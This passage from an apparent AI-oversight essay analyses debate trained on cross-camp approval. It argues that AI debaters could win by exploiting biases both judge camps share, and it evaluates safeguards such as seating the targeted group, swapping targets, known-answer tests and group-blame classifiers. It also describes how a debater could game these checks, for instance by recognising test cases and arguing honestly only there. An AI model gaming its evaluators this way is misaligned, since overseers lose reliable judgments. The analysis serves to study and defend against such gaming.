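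Both rules look fair when we compare the left with the right, since each camp took the dump five times under the pooled score and never under the lowest-camp score. The county had ten years of waste dumps under either rule, but the lowest-camp score probably increased the total harm rather than only moving it. A dump that stays for one year may be a nuisance, while one that stays for ten can spoil the wells and drive families away.

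One objection is that a pooled score might also have led debaters to attack the religious community. If both camps disliked the community so much that attacking it scored better than attacking the rival camp, the change of score would have made no difference. The extra harm falls on outsiders whom both camps dislike a little, because under the pooled score debaters gained more by appealing to the camps' stronger dislike of each other.

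The religious community may also lose its defenders. If the argument that neighbours shouldn't bear every burden because of their faith persuades only the left, it gets a low lowest-camp score, like the privacy argument in the speed camera debate. A small group that has so far persuaded only one camp would often face this problem. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* raises a related worry, that rewarding content for bridging divides can conflict with a community's need to express dissent or protest.

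The county example is a simplification, and its result depends heavily on the tie between the villages. If the soil beside the religious community's village were clearly unsuitable, a good argument about groundwater might outweigh a mild prejudice in both camps. Real panels might also include judges who have friends in the community, or who notice after the third year that the same village keeps losing. So the example doesn't show how often such harm would occur. But Ovadya and Thorburn anticipate the general problem when they write that a system may bridge some divides while worsening others, and that a formula may be unable to balance the two effects.

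### When rivals agree on the wrong answer

People who learn that left and right both accepted a verdict have some reason to trust it. Suppose each camp's majority is correct on 75% of two-sided questions, and the camps err independently. Both are then correct 56.25% of the time and both are wrong 6.25% of the time, so when they agree, they are correct 90% of the time.

This reasoning fails if the same bias misleads both camps. On a question where a shared prejudice leaves each camp only a 25% chance of being right, an agreed verdict is right just 10% of the time. If one question in five has such a bias and nobody can tell which, agreed verdicts are right 74% of the time overall. Agreement is still useful evidence, since a single camp would be right only 65% of the time on the same questions. But an observer who assumed that the camps were independent would be 90% confident in an agreed verdict.

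*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that existing methods of supervising advanced AI, including debate, have no good way to combine evidence with correlated errors. Two rival camps can seem independent because they disagree about so much, but if they share a bias against a common enemy, their agreement about that enemy can be no stronger as evidence than one camp's judgment alone.

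Training on agreement could also make agreement less informative. When left and right reach the same verdict and nobody was trying to make them agree, good evidence is a likely explanation. A debater trained to produce agreement will also look for every way to get it that doesn't depend on good evidence. Ovadya and Thorburn give a harmless example, in which a platform promotes puppy videos and records more approval across divides without improving political discussion.

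It is harder to say whether people would overtrust such verdicts, because that depends on what they know about how the debaters were trained. Li and colleagues think that people trust Community Notes because a diverse group evaluates the notes, whoever wrote them. If the same is true of debate, a panel of rivals could give a mistaken verdict more authority than a one-sided panel could, and the absent party would find it harder to get the case reconsidered.

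The Italian vote shows how agreement can mislead an observer. The Democratic Party had opposed the cut in parliament three times before it entered a coalition with one of the parties that had proposed it. Its deputies then supported the cut in the final vote as part of the coalition agreement. Someone who saw only the 553 votes could have mistaken a bargain for a shared conviction. Judges who vote separately can't make bargains, but a shared prejudice can also lead them to vote the same way.

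A partisan appeal at least leaves evidence in the votes, because a wide gap between the camps is a sign that something other than reasons the camps share may have decided the result. In the farmland example, the common-enemy appeal and the sound reasons win almost the same share of each camp, so nobody could tell from the votes which speech the judges had heard.

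## Ways to stop shared biases from winning debates

If the votes look the same whether the judges heard evidence or an insult to a foreign state, a safeguard has to change who votes or collect something besides votes. Nobody appears to have tested such a safeguard on debaters trained to win approval across camps, so claims about how one would work in a debate rest on reasoning, often with hypothetical numbers, and on experiments from other settings.

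### Seating the people under attack

In the farmland debate, the common-enemy appeal scored +0.6 because the panel had only two camps and it moved both by that much. Suppose the panel gains a third camp of people from the foreign state who work for the companies. The line about people who have never wished the country well moves this camp by −1.0, so the lowest-camp score falls from +0.6 to −1.0. The debater would now do much better with the sound reasons, which might move this camp by only −0.2, since someone can work for a company and still see why a field beside a military base is a special case.

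Konya and colleagues provide a partial precedent. They scored each statement by its lowest approval between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, so a statement that only one side liked scored low.

Including the target on the panel may give it a veto, whose strength depends on how the panel picks a winner. Suppose each debater's score is its result in the camp where it does worst, and the higher score wins. With the sound reasons, the ban's supporter scores −0.2 and the opponent −0.5, so the supporter wins despite the third camp's objection. The supporter loses with the common-enemy appeal, scoring −1.0 to the opponent's −0.6. But if the third camp moves by −1.0 whatever the supporter argues, no case for the ban can win. Employees of a tobacco company might vote this way on whether its product is harmful, which would protect a party that deserves the blame.

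Blair and colleagues describe a family of formulas that could soften the veto. A setting called p slides the score from the plain average (p = 1) to the lowest group's approval (p = −∞). At p = 0, for two groups with approval rates a₁ and a₂, where the first makes up a share w of the panel, the score is

a₁^w × a₂^(1−w)

If the veto is softened and the targeted group is 5% of the panel, the common-enemy appeal scores 61.8% and the sound reasons score 61.3%, so the appeal wins again. The softer veto removes most of the protection for groups that are too small to defend themselves with their own votes.

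Another option is to make sure the group is heard without letting it block the result. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) tests a related idea on comments from Remesh. Its condition, *justified representation*, roughly means that when eight comments are chosen, if an eighth of the participants all approve of the same comment, at least one of them must approve of a chosen comment. On one question, the eight comments with the most approval across groups failed this test, and using a method that guarantees representation lowered the cross-group approval score by about 5%. On another question, the top eight already passed, and the method lowered the score by about 2%. A debate could require judges to read a statement from the people affected before voting, though judges who dislike those people could still ignore it.

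Some groups can't be on the panel. Future generations can't vote, and a government might not let citizens of a hostile state judge its land policy. No one can add "the people who run things" without first deciding who they are. A debater that knows who is on the panel could also attack whichever group is still missing.

### Dividing the judges in many ways

A panel might already include people who reject the prejudice, scattered through both camps. Blair and colleagues' *mean-split score* can make their dissent count without anyone naming them as a group. It uses the voters' opinions on other statements to divide them. For a statement x and a list of m statements, the score is

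B(x) = (1/m) Σ b(share of y's supporters who approve x, share of y's opponents who approve x)

The sum runs over every statement y on the list. Each y divides the voters into those who approve of it and those who don't, and b combines x's approval rates in those two groups into one number, for example by taking the lower rate.

To use this in the farmland debate, the organisers would ask 100 judges to vote on ten statements beforehand. Suppose 65 judges accept the common-enemy appeal. Nine of the statements have nothing to do with the foreign state, and 65% of the judges on each side of them accept the appeal. The tenth is "Most people from that state are honest." Twenty judges agree with it, and only 2 of them accept the appeal, compared with 63 of the other 80. The appeal's mean-split score is

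(9 × 0.65 + 0.10) / 10 = 0.595

The sound reasons, which 62% of judges accept on both sides of every statement, score 0.62 and win.

If the organisers use 50 statements and only one concerns the foreign state, the appeal instead wins with a score of 0.639, because the revealing division counts for only one fiftieth of the total. Blair and colleagues also propose a version that rewards a statement for each pair of its approvers who disagree about other things. This version gives less weight to uneven divisions, so a dissenting minority matters less. Under it, the appeal already wins with ten statements, by 0.385 to 0.371, if the nine unrelated statements divide the judges evenly.

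If all 100 judges accept the appeal, it gets 100% approval on both sides of every division, so no choice of statements helps. Blair and colleagues treat a statement that nearly everyone approves of as the most bridging, and describe their approach as deliberately agnostic about what statements mean.

Tests by Blair and colleagues support dividing voters in more than one way. In approval votes collected during the 2007 French presidential election, the method that Polis uses ranked the centrist François Bayrou 11th of 12 candidates, although 47% of voters approved of him. The method had divided voters into only one set of clusters, and he happened to do badly under it. Both new measures ranked him first. They also gave steadier rankings when the researchers hid some of the votes, which matters because voters on Polis typically see only a fraction of the statements. These tests show that the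 scores are stable, but not that they detect prejudice.

Blair and colleagues suggest giving more weight to substantial comments than to platitudes. Organisers could similarly give extra weight to statements about the absent party, but they would have to guess which prejudice the debater would use.

Scoring debates across camps might require only a few divisions if those divisions capture the main ways people disagree. Andreou and Sirivianos found that adding a second viewpoint axis to the Community Notes model improved its predictions of unseen ratings by 6.0%, while a third improved them by only 0.3%. To test whether a rater's viewpoint carries over to new subjects, they estimated each rater's position on two axes without using notes about COVID-19 or Ukraine, then predicted ratings of notes about those subjects. For both subjects, the second axis improved the predictions more than the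 first did. So it may be possible to sort judges before a debate by how they vote on other matters, although Andreou and Sirivianos couldn't confirm that the axis that carried over was the one they interpret as trust in institutions.

In the earlier example, an anti-elite appeal scored +0.2 because each camp mixed distrustful judges, who moved by +0.8, with trusting ones, who moved by −0.4. Sorting the judges into camps by trust would lower the appeal's score to −0.4, but it would also block an accurate report of corruption if trusting judges refused to believe it. Andreou and Sirivianos leave open whether a note should need agreement across both axes, which would be stricter than the present rule, or across either one, which would be looser.

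### Swapping the target

To detect a bias that every judge shares, experimenters can also replace the disliked group in a transcript with another in the same factual position and show the new version to fresh judges. If the argument depends on reasons, it should persuade them about as well as the original did. The experiments with names on résumés and with Roma bystanders used this method to reveal prejudice in people, but it is untested on debate transcripts.

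In the farmland debate, the replacement has to be a state with the same military power and the same record of broken promises. The experimenters might have to invent a state and describe its conduct. Suppose the common-enemy appeal moves each camp by +0.6 in the original version but only +0.1 with the replacement, while the sound reasons move them by +0.5 in both. If a speech's score is the lower of its two results, the sound reasons win by 0.5 to 0.1.

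A debater could get around this by appealing to a dislike of foreigners in general. "Outsiders have never cared about this soil" works equally well against either state, so the experimenters would also need a version with a domestic buyer. That version would also test "This land is ours." A vague accusation such as "the people who run things" is harder to test because it contains no name to replace. The debater could also include so much of the state's history in its speech that no other state could be substituted, and some of that history might be relevant.

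The larger difficulty is the number of judges needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 65% to 52.5% at the conventional significance threshold, the experimenters would need about 240 judges in each camp for each version. Detecting an effect as small as the one Bos and colleagues measured for blaming politicians would require nearly 6,000. No developer would recruit that many people for every debate. Developers could pool results from many debates to find out whether a debater relies on a particular prejudice, or use AI judges, but AI judges may not share the prejudices of the people they replace.

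### Questions with known answers

*Confirmation bias* attributes systematic errors to human evaluators' biases, and recruiting more judges won't average these errors out. Organisers can at least measure them by including some questions whose answers they already know. For the farmland panel, these might be old disputes, since settled by court records, about whether a foreign company had hidden a purchase. The most useful cases are those in which the company was innocent but the panel's distrust would incline it to find the company guilty.

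A panel also needs cases in which the company was guilty. Otherwise, judges could pass the test by acquitting every foreign company, and a debater trained on the results could learn to defend foreign companies whatever they had done.

*Can we trust the judge?*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, suggests modelling debate judges with *signal detection theory*, which separates how well people can tell two kinds of case apart from which answer they lean toward. If H is the share of guilty companies that judges find guilty, F is the share of innocent ones that they find guilty, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, then

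sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Suppose judges convict 90% of guilty foreign companies and 50% of innocent ones. For domestic companies, the figures are 74% and 26%. The judges' sensitivity is about 1.28 for both, so they are equally good at telling guilt from innocence. But their criterion is about −0.64 for foreign companies and zero for domestic ones, so they need less evidence to convict a foreign company. Asking them to pay closer attention might not remove this difference. The organisers could warn judges about it, give more weight to judges who don't show it, or penalise debaters who win the test cases when arguing for the wrong verdict.

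Comparing judges with the court record would be better than the rater filter in the 2022 version of Community Notes, which compared raters with each other. But test questions have to resemble the ones that decide debates, and debaters may steer toward unusual ones. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* notes that organisers can identify these questions by watching the debaters after training. Organisers could then keep updating the tests.

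A capable debater might also recognise the tests. Disputes that a court has settled are in the past and often include names and dates, so a debater that has read about one could argue honestly there, then go back to arguing from the foreign state's character when a question has no recorded answer. Made-up cases, like the detective stories Liu and colleagues used, would prevent the debater from looking up the answer, but may not provoke the same hostility. Questions such as whether a nation should let foreigners own its land at all have no recorded answers, so judges' results on old fraud cases would be only indirect evidence of how they'll decide such questions.

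The error-tolerant version of debate in the same post would let the opponent overrule some of the judges' answers. Before the debate, the opponent commits to a rule for picking out questions that people answer badly. The rule may cover at most a small share ε of questions, and for those questions the opponent can replace the human answer with its own. In the farmland debate, the opponent might overrule the panel on whether anyone from the foreign state can be trusted, and the supporter would then have to win with arguments about bases and harvests.

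A commenter pointed out that this could also defeat honest arguments. If the opponent picks the rule after seeing the main question, it can use the whole allowance on the few judgments that a sound argument needs. One reply suggests setting ε by having teams of experts check a sample of answers, or by raising ε until the system stops being useful and then lowering it a little. Neither method would reveal a prejudice that the experts also hold.

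### A rule against group blame

Ovadya and Thorburn don't say how they would constrain bridging that relies on prejudice, but elsewhere they discuss automated classifiers that could flag divisive content, including "generalized blame and attribution". In a debate, a classifier could subtract points from any speech that blames a whole people for what its government or some of its members did. The line about people who have never wished the country well would probably lose points, while a claim that one company had hidden its owners would not.

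Some field evidence supports adding a penalty of this kind. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit around the 2024 US election. It randomly assigned participants to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives, which ran for up to six months. One alternative promoted posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning. Another also demoted insults, identity attacks and moral outrage. A third, the closest to a cross-group score, replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.

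Together, the five alternative rankings reduced hostility between the parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. Only two had a statistically significant effect on their own: one demoted insults and identity attacks, and the other added news from credible sources. That fits the idea that predicted approval from both camps isn't enough without a check on content. But the effects were small, and a ranking with a significant effect didn't necessarily work better than one without. Stray and colleagues measured feelings between Republicans and Democrats, so we can't tell whether demoting insults and identity attacks protected anyone outside the two parties.

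A debater trained against the classifier would look for wordings that it misses. "Companies from that country have not always respected the communities in which they operate" might pass because it is polite. So might a list of true crimes by people from the foreign state, with no conclusion attached, or "This land is ours", which blames nobody. If the developers tighten the rule to catch these wordings, they will also penalise more of the legitimate accusations that judges should hear, such as "The tobacco companies misled the public for decades".

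Someone also has to decide which groups the rule covers. If it protects foreigners but not billionaires, the right may see it as a left-wing rule, and if it protects officials, judges who distrust the government may see it as censorship. A cross-group score was attractive partly because it left such decisions to the judges. A narrower rule could require debaters accusing any group to name who did what and give a source. That would allow the documented charge against the tobacco companies but exclude the one against "the people who run things". It would also exclude some true accusations about conduct that powerful people have kept secret.

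### When difficult subjects disappear

Demanding more agreement can also make controversial topics less visible. In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues studied 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. They found that a naive form of bridging could raise the quality of the websites near the top of the ranking, but could also demote links about controversial topics. They suggest that a platform that wants to keep those topics visible may need to take topic into account when ranking.

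Community Notes shows a similar pattern. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X had published 27.2% of notes about scams and fraud but only 6.7% of notes about immigration. Some of the immigration notes may have been worse, but people on both sides also find it easier to agree that a fake giveaway is a fraud than to agree on a claim about immigration.

Debates have some protection because both debaters face the same question and the judges compare them with each other, so a speech on immigration doesn't have to get more approval than a speech on fake giveaways. The protection weakens if developers drop debates in which no speech won over every camp, since these would often be the debates about immigration or war. It also weakens if a debater can choose which part of a question to argue. On whether foreign companies should own farmland, for example, it might talk only about soil erosion, which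 offends nobody, and leave out the military base. Developers could follow Milli and colleagues and compare scores only within a topic. Judges could also ask debaters to return to a point they had avoided.

Adding safeguards increases the share of sound arguments that are rejected. If each of five safeguards independently rejected 10% of sound arguments, together they would reject 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). Arguments that accuse someone would probably be rejected most often, because giving the target a seat, dividing judges by trust and forbidding group blame all make it harder to win with an accusation.

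### Which safeguard catches which appeal

The table gives predictions for three closing lines from the farmland debate.

| Safeguard | "These people have never wished our country well" | "This land is ours" | "The people who run things will sell it out from under you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seating the target | Catches it if the foreign buyers have their own camp | May catch it if they feel excluded | Misses it, because nobody knows whom to seat |
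| Many divisions | Catches it if enough judges dissent | Probably misses it, because few judges object | Catches it if one division separates trusting from distrustful judges |
| Swapping the target | Catches it | Catches it if the new buyer is domestic | Misses it, because there is no name to replace |
| Known answers | May reveal the bias behind it | May reveal a preference for compatriots | May reveal the bias if the tests include honest officials |
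| Rule against group blame | Catches it | Misses it | Catches it only if the rule covers unnamed groups |

Attacks on a named enemy look easiest to catch, because they provide a group to seat as judges or a name to replace. The appeal "This land is ours" is the most likely to get past the safeguards, because it sounds friendly and the clearest test for it requires a second version of the debate with a domestic buyer. For the vague attack on elites, the best protection may be to divide the judges by trust and require debaters to name the people they accuse.

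Developers wouldn't need to use every method in every debate. A classifier takes little enough compute to run on each speech, while the swap could be an occasional audit with a penalty for any debater that fails. Suppose an appeal adds 0.1 to a speech's score and the audit covers one debate in 50. Even if the audit never made a mistake, leaving the appeal out would be the better policy only if the penalty were more than 5 points, 50 times the gain. If the audit caught only half of the offending speeches, the penalty would have to be more than 10 points. With penalties that large, false alarms would do a lot of harm, and a debater might respond by never mentioning the foreign state at all, even when the field overlooks a runway.
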